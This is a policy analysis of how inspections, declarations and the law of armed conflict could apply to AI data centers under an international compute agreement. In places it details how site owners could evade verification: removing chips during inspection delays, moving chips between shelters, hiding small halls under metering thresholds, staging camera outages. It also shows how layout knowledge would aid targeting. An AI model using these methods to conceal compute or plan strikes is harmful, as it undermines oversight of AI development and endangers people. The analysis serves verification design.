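The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection in another member state. Its negotiators expected some requests to concern military bases or factories with valuable trade secrets. They therefore gave the host a right to protect sensitive things unrelated to the convention, along with a duty to show that it was complying. The two sides settle the details on the spot, in a procedure called managed access. The host may:

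- remove papers and cover sensitive equipment
- log off computers
- limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present
- let inspectors choose a number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to a particular area

If the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion some other way.

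Most of these measures would suit a data center. Inspectors counting chips do not need to read the screens, and the host could cover labels that identify customers. Random selection is less reliable. Suppose a site has 20 halls and the owner has put undeclared chips in two of them. Inspectors who open five halls at random have a 45 percent chance of finding at least one with undeclared chips, and opening ten raises the chance to 76 percent.

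The convention also lets the host wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before admitting them to the site. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. An owner could remove 100,000 chips, or about 1,400 racks, in 350 truckloads of four racks each, which is slightly more than three loads an hour over the 108 hours. An inspector reviewing the exit records would notice that much traffic, but the chips would already be elsewhere.

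No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so it is uncertain how well managed access would work in a real dispute. Inspectors have carried out thousands of routine inspections at declared sites, but hosts have less reason to resist those.

### How the IAEA handles plant designs

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to ask for no more information than it needs. When a state regards a plant's design as particularly sensitive, inspectors can examine the drawings on the state's premises. The state does not have to send the drawings to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, provided they stay available for later checks.

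A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access but lets the host state restrict it for reasons such as the physical protection of the site. The restrictions must still allow the agency to obtain credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material. A state can therefore cover a control panel, but it cannot cite security to keep a whole room closed.

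In practice, the agency reveals much more about quantities than about layouts. Its 2009 report on Iran gave the uranium balance at Natanz to the kilogram but did not include a plan of the halls. An AI inspectorate could likewise report that a site held 98,000 chips rather than the declared 100,000, while keeping the floor plan confidential.

This approach depends on trust in the inspectorate. The IAEA answers to a board of many governments, and a state can reject individual inspectors. If the United States and China inspected each other directly, no neutral body would keep the drawings from the other side's air force. Leaving the drawings on site would still make them harder to copy, but inspectors could remember what they saw. Confidentiality is also of little use if the design is already known, as Fordow's was before the first inspection.

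### A surface site that satellites can already see

Declaring the location of a site like Colossus 2 adds almost no security risk for its owner, because anyone planning a missile strike can already find the coordinates on a map. Leaving the address out of a treaty declaration would inconvenience the verifier without making the site harder to attack.

A diagram of the internal wiring can show an attacker how to shut a site down with fewer strikes. Suppose a 200 MW site has ten 30 MW transformers, so it can lose three and still run at full power. An attacker who sees only the transformers might plan ten strikes to shut the site down. If the wiring diagram shows that all ten transformers feed through two switch rooms, two strikes would be enough.

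Inspectors can do most of their work without that diagram. They need to walk through the halls to count chips, and they need meters that measure all the electricity entering the computing equipment to check power use. They may also have to see part of the wiring to confirm that no cable bypasses a meter. The host could show them that part on site and withhold the rest, along with guard schedules and the location of spare transformers. At a visible surface site, then, the host can protect most of its legitimate secrets without hiding the chips or power use that an agreement would limit.

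### A buried site with an unknown layout

Secrecy and transparency are harder to reconcile for a buried data center because its layout is both the main secret and something inspectors have to check. Inspectors cannot rule out another hall behind a wall unless they know the shape of the tunnels, but an attacker could use the same knowledge to decide where to aim.

Consider the 150 MW mine again, with 90,000 square meters of halls somewhere beneath 4 square kilometers of mountain. An attacker who knows only the mountain and drops a penetrating bomb at random has this chance of hitting above a hall:

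90,000 ÷ 4,000,000 = 2.25 percent

If an attacker without the plan drops twelve bombs, the number the United States dropped on Fordow, the chance that at least one lands above a hall is about 24 percent. An attacker with the plan could aim all twelve at halls or ventilation shafts. The plan's real advantage would be smaller than this suggests, because shafts and entrances are often visible from above and a deep hall may survive a bomb that lands directly over it. Still, keeping the layout secret has military value that keeping Colossus 2's address secret does not have.

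The IAEA's practice suggests a partial solution. Inspectors could study the plans inside the mine and measure the halls relative to one another, with instruments that have no satellite positioning and never leave the site. They could confirm the number and size of the halls without taking away a map that shows which point on the surface each hall lies under. The host would have to let them test the instruments, since a host that controlled the scanner could make it leave out a room.

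Some detection methods would defeat this arrangement. A gravity survey on the mountainside might reveal an undeclared cavity, but it would also show roughly where the declared ones are. The host therefore has a good reason to refuse such a survey whether or not it has a hidden hall. Inspectors could instead probe the tunnel walls from inside and record everything that passes through the entrances. These checks take longer and may miss a separate complex with its own entrance elsewhere on the mountain.

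Managed access can reduce what inspectors learn about a buried site, but they would still remember the route from the entrance to the halls, and a trained observer can estimate distance and direction on foot. The owner therefore has to assume that a rival will gain some information useful for targeting. This information matters less if the site has other protection. If the halls are too deep for any bomb to reach, for example, the layout is less useful to an attacker, and the owner can show more of it.

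## Declared data centers under the law of armed conflict

A state that declares an AI data center gives its rivals information they could use to attack the site. In return, an agreement could make declared sites illegal to attack. The law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight during a war, already forbids attacks on data centers that do only civilian work. But a site can lose that protection through military use, and a declaration does not change its legal status.

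### The two-part test in Article 52

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the Protocol, every object is either civilian or a military objective. Article 52 lets armed forces attack an object only if both of these conditions hold:

- By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object makes "an effective contribution to military action".
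- Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

Whether a data center is a military objective depends mainly on its "use" (what it does now) and "purpose" (what its owner intends it to do later). Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that ordinary infrastructure is not military by nature. It becomes a military objective through use or purpose, and it is civilian again once the military use ends and there is no good reason to expect further military use. Attackers must judge each object separately, so a state cannot treat a rival's whole AI industry as one target.

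By June 2025, 175 states had joined the Protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. They include Russia, Ukraine, China, the UAE and Bahrain. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, while Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. The two-part test still binds those six states because it is also part of customary law, the rules that states accept as binding even without a treaty. The Protocol's bans on reprisals and on attacking nuclear power stations go further than customary law, so whether a state has joined matters more for those bans.

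### A civilian cloud site

A data center that hosts bank accounts and hospital records and does no military work is a civilian object. Nobody may attack it, however much the economy depends on it. Its owner's military contracts do not change its status unless this site helps to fulfill them.

Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon, but that alone did not make its Gulf sites lawful targets. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that American contractors generally have to store government data in the United States or on Defense Department premises. But armed forces want AI computing close to where they fight, because data takes time to travel. Any military use of the Gulf sites was therefore more likely to involve running AI than storing data.

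ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) takes the possibility of military use seriously but finds that the public record does not establish whether the strikes were lawful. The researcher Vincent Boulanin was firmer, telling Euronews (2026) that the infrastructure was "very likely" purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the Iranian strikes likely war crimes but finds too little information to judge the US and Israeli strikes on Tehran.

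Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces. This explanation weakens Iran's case, because an attacker must establish that role before firing and, in case of doubt, presume that the object is civilian.

A state might also argue that a data center's profits and taxes pay for the war. The United States accepts attacks on "war-sustaining" objects, such as oil exports that finance an enemy's army. Most states and scholars reject this view because almost any productive business would qualify. If the US view prevailed, an AI company that earned enough foreign revenue could become a target without doing any military work.

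### A site shared with the armed forces

If an army rents a tenth of the servers in a building to process intelligence, the building contributes to military action. It is then a military objective if disabling it would hamper the army's operations, regardless of what the other servers are used for.

When only part of a data center is military, the majority view is that the whole building is a lawful target. A minority view, which Just Security supports, is that the rest stays civilian if an attacker can identify and precisely strike the military part. A missile can rarely strike that precisely inside a server hall, so the disagreement matters more for cyberattacks.

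Each building on a campus is classified separately, so if one of four halls does military work, the other three remain civilian objects. But if the operator's software moves military jobs among all four, an attacker could argue that every hall contributes to military action. This is a realistic problem because, as *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) points out, cloud companies may store military and civilian data on the same machines, separated only by software.

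Dispersed sites also need separate assessments, even if one company owns them all. Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* criticizes the case for 21 strikes on the Russian online retailer Wildberries for seeming to treat the company itself as the target. An attacker planning to hit 20 AI data centers would need evidence about each one. In Just Security's view, if all 20 held copies of the same military data, destroying one would still offer some advantage, but only a small one. A small advantage justifies less harm to civilians than a large one would.

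### A site training a model with expected military uses

Whether an attacker may strike a training run depends on how certain the military use is. The evidence has to be strong enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the armed forces will in fact use the site, or what it produces. The same data center could pass through three stages:

1. A company trains a general model that the army might buy. The military use is speculative, and the site is civilian.
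2. The army has ordered the model and will use it to plan operations next month. The site now has a military purpose, and an enemy may attack it if a delay would give that enemy a definite advantage.
3. Training is over and the army runs the model elsewhere. The earlier training no longer counts, so the site is civilian again unless it still updates the model or does other military work.

Most advanced models fall somewhere between the first two stages. Just Security cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude during the war with Iran. An enemy could argue that any successor model would go to the same customer. Prior military use is better evidence than the possibility of a sale, but the enemy would still have to show that the armed forces were going to adopt the new model and that delaying it would affect their operations.

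The attack on Yandex raises the same question. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reports that the two supercomputers at Sasovo train neural networks, but neural networks have both military uses, such as guiding drones, and civilian ones, such as ranking search results. Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026) reports that Kyiv describes its strikes as retaliation.

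Retaliation does not legally justify the strikes, because the Protocol forbids reprisals (normally illegal acts meant to make an enemy obey the law) against civilian objects. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to it. Ukraine's strike was lawful only if Sasovo itself met the test in Article 52. Russia's strikes were likewise lawful only if their targets met that test. Its defense ministry called them a "forced digital detox", which describes the effect on internet users and does not identify any military use.

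### Proportionality and precautions

Even when a data center is a military objective, an attack is illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property, but not inconvenience. An attacker must therefore consider a foreseeable death after a hospital loses its records, but not a delayed food order.

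The October outages in Russia disrupted glucose monitoring, so military planners will find it harder to claim they could not foresee medical harm from an attack on a large cloud site. They may still not know which services a particular building hosts. Hickey and colleagues therefore advise companies to publicize that their sites are civilian and what harm an attack would cause.

States disagree about whether an attacker must count damage to civilian servers in a building that the military also uses. If a hall holds 100,000 chips and the army uses 10,000 of them, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would require the attacker to weigh the loss of the other 90,000. The United States and Israel would count harm to people and to neighboring buildings, but not to those chips.

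Article 57 also requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and choose methods that limit civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one where an attack would endanger civilians least. Article 58 requires the defender, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas and to protect civilians from the effects of attacks.

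| Choice by the owner | Proportionality | Attacker's precautions | Defender's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burial | Less blast damage outside, but cutting the power may harm nearby towns | Use of the halls is harder to verify | Shelters staff, but does not separate military work |
| Mixed use | More civilian harm to weigh | A cyberattack or partial strike may be a feasible alternative | Conflicts with the duty if separation is feasible |
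| Remote siting | Less civilian harm to weigh | Fewer people to warn or avoid | Helps to fulfill it |

A civilian data center does not become a military objective because it is buried or remote. If a buried site does military work, an attacker who cannot reach the chips might attack its substation instead. The law then requires the attacker to assess the substation itself, including the effect on any homes or hospitals it supplies. Giving the site its own power line reduces the danger to those civilians, but also makes an attack on the line easier to justify.

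Remote siting involves a similar trade-off. It keeps a possible target away from civilians, but with fewer people nearby, an attacker can more easily argue that a strike is proportionate. Supporters of MAIM recommend it partly for that reason. But states have to decide where to build long before they know what military work a data center might do. In *Data Centers at War*, Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) warn that such peacetime decisions may determine how much danger civilians face in a war.

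The Stargate UAE data center is near an air base that hosts American troops. Being close to the base does not by itself make the data center a military objective, but a missile aimed at the base could hit the data center's staff.

Governments can avoid mixed use by keeping military computing on separate premises. South Korea has a dedicated military data center, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modules that also keep military computing separate. Israel argues that it cannot get the advanced chips and storage it needs from state-owned data centers alone. Since Article 58 requires only what is feasible, such a shortage could excuse some sharing with civilian users.

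### What a declaration could prove

Declaring a data center to an inspectorate could strengthen its protection under existing law by providing evidence of how it is used. If inspectors regularly reported that no armed force used the site, an attacker could hardly claim to have reasonably believed otherwise. But the inspectors would need to know who the customers were as well as how many chips were running, and an agreement that only limits training runs might not give them that information.

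If a data center did military work, an honest inspection report would help an enemy show that it was a lawful target. States would therefore have a reason not to declare such sites, which are the ones other states would most want to see.

An AI agreement could avoid this by having the parties promise not to attack any data center whose owner had declared it, opened it to inspectors and kept to the permitted work. The promise could cover sites that do some lawful military work, which the ordinary law of armed conflict does not protect. Several older rules work similarly.

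| Precedent | Conditions for protection | When protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations | An attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses | The site gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations, and an attack is the only feasible way to stop it |
| Demilitarized zones | The parties agree, and combatants, mobile weapons and war-related activity leave the zone | One party commits a material breach |
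| Cultural property under the 1999 rules | An international committee lists the site, and its owner promises no military use | Military use makes it a military objective, and an attack is the only feasible way to end that use |
| India–Pakistan pact | The site is a nuclear installation in either country | The text has no exception for military use |
| IAEA resolutions | The nuclear facility is for peaceful purposes | An attacker can deny that the purpose is peaceful |

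### Dams and nuclear power stations

Article 56 of the Protocol protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations because an attack could release floodwater or radiation. An AI data center contains nothing comparable, so supporters of a similar rule for data centers would have to base it on the civilian services the centers provide or on the danger of escalation.

Even for nuclear sites, the protection is narrow. Article 56 covers power stations but not enrichment plants, so it would not have covered Fordow. Völkerrechtsblog calls the article "underinclusive" for singling out power stations. The United States, Israel and Iran are also not parties to the Protocol, and customary law requires only that they take "particular care" when attacking such sites.

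The record is poor in the one recent war where both sides are bound. Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, and *Dangerous forces* (Zeith and Giorgou, 2022) describes persistent alarm about a reactor accident as fighting continued around the plant. The Kakhovka dam collapsed in June 2023 while Russia controlled it, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other.

### Demilitarized zones and cultural property

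Under Article 60, warring parties can agree to keep an area free of fighting, and neither may cancel the agreement on its own while the other respects it. In 1982, Britain and Argentina agreed on a neutral zone for civilians around the cathedral in Port Stanley, though the Falklands War ended a day later. In 1993, the commanders of the Bosnian government and Bosnian Serb forces signed an agreement to demilitarize the town of Srebrenica, but the government troops kept some of their weapons. Two years later, Bosnian Serb forces overran the town and murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

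The conditions for such a zone would be hard for an AI data center to meet. All activity linked to the war effort must stop, but a model that serves millions of users may also answer questions from soldiers or arms manufacturers.

The rules on cultural property are a closer precedent for a declared, buried site. The 1954 Hague Convention lets states register shelters for movable cultural property. A shelter normally has to be far from industrial centers and military targets, but it can be anywhere if bombs are very unlikely to damage it. In 1978 Germany registered the Barbarastollen, a disused mine tunnel near Freiburg that holds microfilm copies of historical archives. The convention therefore treats a strong structure as a reason to grant legal protection, not as a sign that the owner is hiding something. Few states have used the register, and no attack has tested the German tunnel's status.

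The 1999 protocol to the convention added stronger protection for listed sites. Before attacking a listed site that an enemy is using for military purposes, a commander must normally give a warning and allow time for the use to stop. The order to attack must come from the highest operational level of command. An AI agreement could copy these steps, since a warning would give an owner time to shut down a forbidden workload.

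However, the system depends on states being party to the 1999 protocol, and Russia is not. In 2023 the committee gave provisional protection to 20 Ukrainian sites, including St. Sophia's Cathedral in Kyiv. A blast damaged the cathedral during a Russian air attack in June 2025.

### The India–Pakistan pact

Neither India nor Pakistan is a party to Additional Protocol I, but they have their own agreement on nuclear sites, which they signed on 31 December 1988 and which took effect in January 1991. Each promises not to damage the other's nuclear installations, directly or indirectly, and not to encourage anyone else to do so. The agreement covers enrichment and reprocessing plants as well as reactors, so it protects sites with obvious military importance.

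Every 1 January, each government gives the other the latitude and longitude of its installations. They exchanged lists for the 35th consecutive year in January 2026, less than eight months after fighting each other with missiles and drones. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site in that conflict or any earlier one since the pact began.

This is the best evidence that hostile states can exchange target coordinates and still leave the targets alone. But the pact has no inspections, and after the first exchange in 1992, each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant. Both countries also have other reasons for restraint, since radiation from a bombed reactor could drift across the border and the attack could provoke a nuclear response. The record does not show how much of the restraint comes from the pact itself.

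### IAEA resolutions on attacks

In resolutions from 1985 and 1990, the IAEA's General Conference treated armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of the principles of the UN Charter. They followed Israel's 1981 destruction of an Iraqi reactor that the agency had been inspecting. The UN Security Council condemned that attack, but Israel faced little lasting punishment.

The General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot legally require states not to attack a site. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities that the IAEA inspected. That September, Iran proposed a new resolution against such attacks but withdrew it before a vote.

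The resolutions protect peaceful facilities, so a state that suspects a weapons program can claim that a site does not qualify. A promise to protect permitted AI work would have the same weakness unless someone other than the attacker decided what was permitted.

### Legal protection in place of hardening

The case for legal protection is partly about cost. Consider an ordinary surface site of 150 MW, which costs about $5.6 billion to build. Suppose it faces a 10 percent chance of an attack that would destroy half its value, and that hardening for $135 million would prevent the damage in 60 percent of cases:

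expected saving from hardening = 0.10 × 0.60 × $2.8 billion = $168 million

On these invented numbers, hardening is worth the money. If a pledge halved the chance of attack from 10 percent to 5 percent, the expected saving from hardening would fall to $84 million, which is less than it costs. A reduction to just below about 8 percent would be enough to make hardening not worth the money.

A pledge is also easy to extend to another site, and it leaves the roofs and halls open to inspection. It does not have to be perfect, since even an aggressive government may hesitate to break a clear promise in front of its allies. India and Pakistan have kept exchanging coordinates even though they do not trust each other very much.

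Many states would still not rely on a pledge not to attack declared data centers. Such a pledge is most likely to fail at the start of a war, when the owner needs it most, whereas the protection of a concrete wall does not depend on the attacker keeping a promise. The states most likely to attack may not have signed the pledge, and armed groups cannot sign it. Brookings makes a related point about American data centers abroad, arguing that no agreement with the host country can guarantee their physical safety.

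The calculation above covers only financial losses, so it suits commercial data centers much better than military ones. A government that expected to lose a war without its AI systems would not accept even a small chance that a rival would break its promise.

Legal protection could most plausibly replace expensive defenses against another major power, such as newly dug caverns, if that power was a party to the agreement and valued it. It would be a poor substitute for nets and blast walls, which cost much less and also protect against drones launched by people who have not agreed to spare the data centers.

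### A no-attack pledge and MAIM

MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage, and a government could not credibly threaten to sabotage a data center it had pledged not to attack. A pledge worded as broadly as the India–Pakistan pact would ban missile strikes, destructive cyberattacks, and paying criminals to damage equipment.

Even without a pledge, MAIM would be hard to reconcile with existing law. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. A missile strike on a data center in peacetime would start an armed conflict, so the attacker would also have to satisfy Article 52. If a private company was training a general model, the fear that the model might one day give the company's country total dominance would probably be too speculative to count as a definite military advantage. The attacker would have a better argument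 if the armed forces ran the project or had firm plans to use the model.

Supporters of MAIM, who regard sabotage as self-defense, could accept a pledge that protected only sites doing permitted work. MIRI's draft agreement similarly allows attacks to stop forbidden AI development under certain conditions. The pledge and MAIM would then apply to different data centers, but somebody would have to decide when a site had lost its protection.

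If each government decided for itself, an owner would gain little, because a rival could cite secret intelligence and strike. If an inspectorate had to rule first, the owner would be safer, but the delay could help a cheater. In the earlier breakout example, a forbidden run at a 150 MW site took 69 days, and other states needed 27 days to stop it on the surface or 46 days in a mine. Adding 30 days for a ruling gives:

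surface site: 27 + 30 = 57 days, leaving 12 days to spare

buried site: 46 + 30 = 76 days, a week too late

A shorter deadline would help only if the inspectorate could meet it and no accused state could block the ruling. The parties could also require the owner to shut down the disputed chips while the inspectorate considered the case. If inspectors could confirm the shutdown, the 30 days would not help a cheater, and other states would have no immediate reason to attack.

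## Rules that would permit protection and forbid concealment

An inspectorate ruling on a disputed data center would need a standard for telling protection from concealment. No existing treaty has one that fits. The four-question test below is a synthesis of the missile agreements, the nuclear inspections in Iran and the proposals for AI agreements, and no government has adopted it:

1. Did the owner declare the site before construction began?
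2. Does the measure hide a fact that the agreement limits?
3. Would a less obscuring measure protect the site as well?
4. Do inspections replace the visibility that the measure takes away?

An undeclared site would break the rules, though data centers that predate the agreement would have until a fixed deadline to declare. The owner of a declared site could use any protective measure that hides nothing the agreement limits, including concrete of any thickness. A measure that hides something the agreement limits would be allowed only if inspectors could still establish what it hides and no less obscuring measure would protect the site equally well.

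The questions draw on Iran's declaration of Fordow after construction had begun, the shelters that hid the size of Minuteman silos, and START's requirement that owners open garage roofs on request.

Inspectors cannot see an owner's motive, so the test does not depend on it. An honest owner can therefore fail, and failure should not lead straight to punishment. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest responses of increasing severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary halt to use of the chips, and partial penalties.

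### Six hard cases

The table applies the test to an agreement that caps each country's AI chips, bans large training runs and relies on both satellites and inspectors.

| Case | Declared first? | Hides a limited fact? | Less obscuring option? | Do inspections replace the lost visibility? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine site with inspectors | Yes | Yes, the number of chips | Not against missiles | Yes, while access lasts | Allowed with continuous access |
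| Anti-drone nets over a roof | Yes | Only if they hide the fans | Yes, an open mesh | Yes | Open mesh allowed |
| Forty small sites | Yes | Not directly | Sometimes, fewer sites | With enough inspectors | Allowed if inspectors can cover them |
| Chips moved among shelters | Yes | Yes, the number of chips | Usually, spreading the chips out | Only if they count every shelter at once | Usually forbidden |
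| Decoy buildings | Only if the owner reports them | Yes, the number of working sites | Usually | Only if inspectors can enter | Allowed if declared and unable to run chips |
| Undeclared hall in a declared mine | No | Yes | Irrelevant | No | Forbidden |

The mine's owner could justify burial by citing the threat of cruise missiles, but not of drones alone, since nets and walls would stop most drones. If inspectors left, as they did at Fordow, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require the owner to switch off the chips, but somebody would still have to confirm that they were off. The owner could help by taking down a section of the power line where satellites can see the gap. If the site ran on diesel instead, analysts could watch for fuel trucks.

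Nets hide cooling fans only if the mesh is fine or the owner adds camouflage. Suppose the wires are 5 millimeters thick and 20 centimeters apart. The share of the view they block is:

1 − (1 − 0.5 ÷ 20)² ≈ 5 percent

Most attack drones are too wide to fit through such a net, but an analyst could still count fans a meter or more across. An owner who wanted a solid roof would have to show that the net was not enough and let inspectors count the chips inside.

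Splitting 200 MW among forty declared sites gives each about 5 MW. By the earlier estimates, an owner who expected five hits would do no better with forty sites than with twenty, but one who expected eight could justify all forty. An undeclared forty-first site is a greater concern, because it would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors can't rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner actively hides it.

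Small discrepancies could also add up. If each of the forty sites held 2.5 percent more chips than declared, the surplus would fill another whole site. Inspectors could detect this by comparing national totals, because honest counting errors of that size would mostly cancel out, leaving the total off by about 0.4 percent. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each separate check at half the overall limit, so that two small violations cannot combine into a large one.

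Moving chips among shelters makes them harder to count. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips but keeps 120,000 in four shelters, and inspectors visit one shelter a week. The state could move the extra 20,000, about 70 truckloads, out of each shelter before the visit. To detect them, inspectors would have to stop all movement and count all four shelters at once. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the agreement's technical body must approve each move and inspectors can watch it, which removes most of the secrecy the moves are meant to provide. Most owners could spread their chips out instead of moving them.

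A state could tell inspectors that a decoy is empty and still fool an attacker outside the agreement. But under the draft, the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China, so a declared decoy would not fool either country. A decoy with real power and cooling would also give its owner somewhere to install hidden chips. An agreement could therefore allow declared sheds with dummy fans but treat empty halls with real power and cooling as data centers.

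For an undeclared hall inside a declared mine, inspectors at least know where to look. In the 150 MW example, a secret 20 MW hall would raise the site's total power use from 172.5 to 195.5 MW. If the flow of cooling water stayed the same, the water would leave warmer by:

23,000 kW ÷ (4 kJ per kg per °C × 4,300 kg per second) ≈ 1.3°C

Meters on the power lines and the water outlet would show the rise in power use and water temperature from an added hall. A 1 MW hall might still go unnoticed, because it would add less than 1 percent to the power use and warm the water by less than 0.1°C. A hall that size could hold about 1,100 H100-equivalents, roughly 70 times the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. The meters would not detect a hall with its own hidden power line and water outlet.

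Old mines also contain many empty spaces that their owners do not plan to use. Owners should have to declare these too, and inspectors could seal them.

### Inspections and design checks at data centers

Baker and colleagues describe how several nuclear inspection methods could work at data centers. Design checks would begin during construction. Once the building opened, tamper-evident cameras would record whether anyone moved chips or interfered with the monitoring equipment, and inspectors could review the recordings on site. Data centers commonly have security cameras already.

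Inspectors would also trace randomly chosen chips from the factory to their eventual destruction. If a state had diverted 2 percent of its registered chips, inspectors who asked to see 150 of them, chosen at random, would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95 percent

This sample would provide no information about chips the state never registered, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that chips already in use when an agreement starts would be a challenge.

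Their paper classes design checks, cameras, satellite images and visits to suspected sites as supplements to its six main layers of verification, because each is too limited in scope or can be evaded even when inspectors do it well. Checking the design of one building, for example, does not reveal whether there is a second site. These judgments come from published research and 18 expert interviews, not from trials at working data centers.

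Supplementary checks can still help, because a state that evades one may expose itself to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of an owner who builds underground to avoid satellites. This would probably cost more and require more accomplices, any of whom could reveal the project.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but says it is labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Resident inspectors could fill some of the gaps. Scher and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, so two inspectors at each would require 670 to 2,650 people. The 2023 estimate is probably too low, but many of the sites have few or no AI chips.

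Equipment can reduce the number of inspectors needed. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The agency also publishes advice on designing nuclear plants that are easy to inspect. A buried data center designed on similar advice might have few entrances, one metered power supply and walls that inspectors can reach from both sides.

### Comparing the rules

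No single rule covers all six cases.

| Rule | What it helps to detect or prevent | Cost to the owner's security | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice of excavation | Secret halls | Reveals a site before its defenses are ready | Existing mines and tunnels |
| Openings on request | Equipment hidden under covers | Exposes the equipment briefly | Useless for buried halls |
| Design information verification | Hidden rooms at declared sites | Inspectors learn the layout | Later digging and other sites |
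| Monitored entrances | Secret deliveries and removals | Low | An entrance nobody knows about |
| Chip counts | Missing or unlisted chips at declared sites | Low | Chips at undeclared sites |
| Limits on the number of sites | More sites than inspectors can cover | Fewer chips may survive an attack | Undeclared sites |
| Bans on chosen kinds of siting | Places where inspection is impractical | Depends on the place | Monitors must still detect violations |

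For buried sites, a rule requiring notice before digging may be the most useful, because digging is often easier to see than a finished hall. Analysts who found an unannounced hall would not have to prove its purpose, because digging it without notice would already be a violation. The rule would have to exempt subways and ordinary mines. It could be limited to sites where the owner planned to bring in more than, say, 5 MW for computing, but the parties might then argue about what a new power line was for.

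Opening a cover on request is a "cooperative measure", the arms control term for a step a state takes to make its own compliance easier to see. This would work for nets and movable roofs. An attacker could time a strike for the opening, so the owner should be able to choose the hour within a short period, and each country should be allowed only a few requests a year.

Inspectors who monitor only a site's entrances learn less about its layout. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors outside a former missile factory weigh departing vehicles and sometimes x-ray them. A full server rack weighs more than a tonne, so similar checks at a mine would detect racks on their way in or out. They would be less likely to detect a few loose chips in a car.

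A limit on the number of sites could keep them few enough for inspectors to visit regularly, but an owner under frequent attack has a good reason to add more. The parties could raise the limit whenever they paid for more inspectors. Otherwise a tight inspection budget would determine how well a state could protect itself.

The seabed is a good candidate for a siting ban because it hides chips well but gives them little protection. Teague and colleagues note that ordinary underwater speakers can disrupt hard drives within minutes, and that the 2022 explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines showed how hard it is to identify a saboteur on the seabed. A ban could exempt small commercial capsules, since a secret training site would have a very different design. Teague and colleagues also suggest that parties host one another's underwater microphones. They expect that a state would attract suspicion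 if it refused.

Smelters and other heavy industrial plants are a more likely hiding place for large AI clusters, so an agreement could ban clusters inside them. START similarly kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites, which made both easier to monitor. The ban should not cover data centers next to industrial plants or power stations, because companies have good commercial reasons to build there.

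Scher and colleagues considered a rule against building data centers near cities. They left it out of their draft because many data centers are already near cities and because they expected that other states could shut one down without much collateral damage.

### A model clause

A clause based on the four questions might read:

> 1. Each Party may bury, harden or disperse its declared sites.
> 2. A Party may use a measure that impedes verification of a limit in this Agreement only if it declares the measure before starting work, no measure that obscures less gives comparable protection, and inspectors can verify the limit by other means.
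> 3. If inspectors and their instruments cannot verify the limit for more than 24 hours, the Party shall switch off the chips concerned and let the other Parties confirm that they are off.

Like START's rule on concealment, the clause omits the word "deliberate". Both sides could still exploit it.

An owner could claim to have secret intelligence of an attack so severe that only a site inside a mountain would give "comparable protection". The parties could require the owner to name the type of weapon it feared, but not its intelligence source. An owner could also announce plans to build in fifty mines and then build in only one, which would force other states to watch them all. To limit this, notices could expire after a year if work had not begun.

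The 24-hour allowance is risky at a large site. In 24 hours, the 150 MW mine could complete a training run about 14 times the size of the draft's limit. The owner might stage a camera failure every few weeks and resume the run from a saved copy each time. The parties could add up the gaps over a year and require slow connections between groups of chips to make a single gap less useful for training.

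An owner under attack could not always declare a net before putting it up. An emergency exception could give the owner three days to report it, but the owner might then use a false alarm to hide the delivery of undeclared chips. Inspectors would therefore need to recount the chips after every emergency.

A rival planning an attack could first object to every net and wall, hoping to leave the site undefended. It could also recommend a "less obscuring" measure that it knew how to defeat. Or it could withdraw its inspectors, say the site was too dangerous, and demand a shutdown 24 hours later. The IAEA had real safety reasons for withdrawing from Iran in 2025, so the clause could not treat every withdrawal as a pretext. Inspectors from neutral countries and instruments that kept recording after the inspectors left would make a false withdrawal harder.

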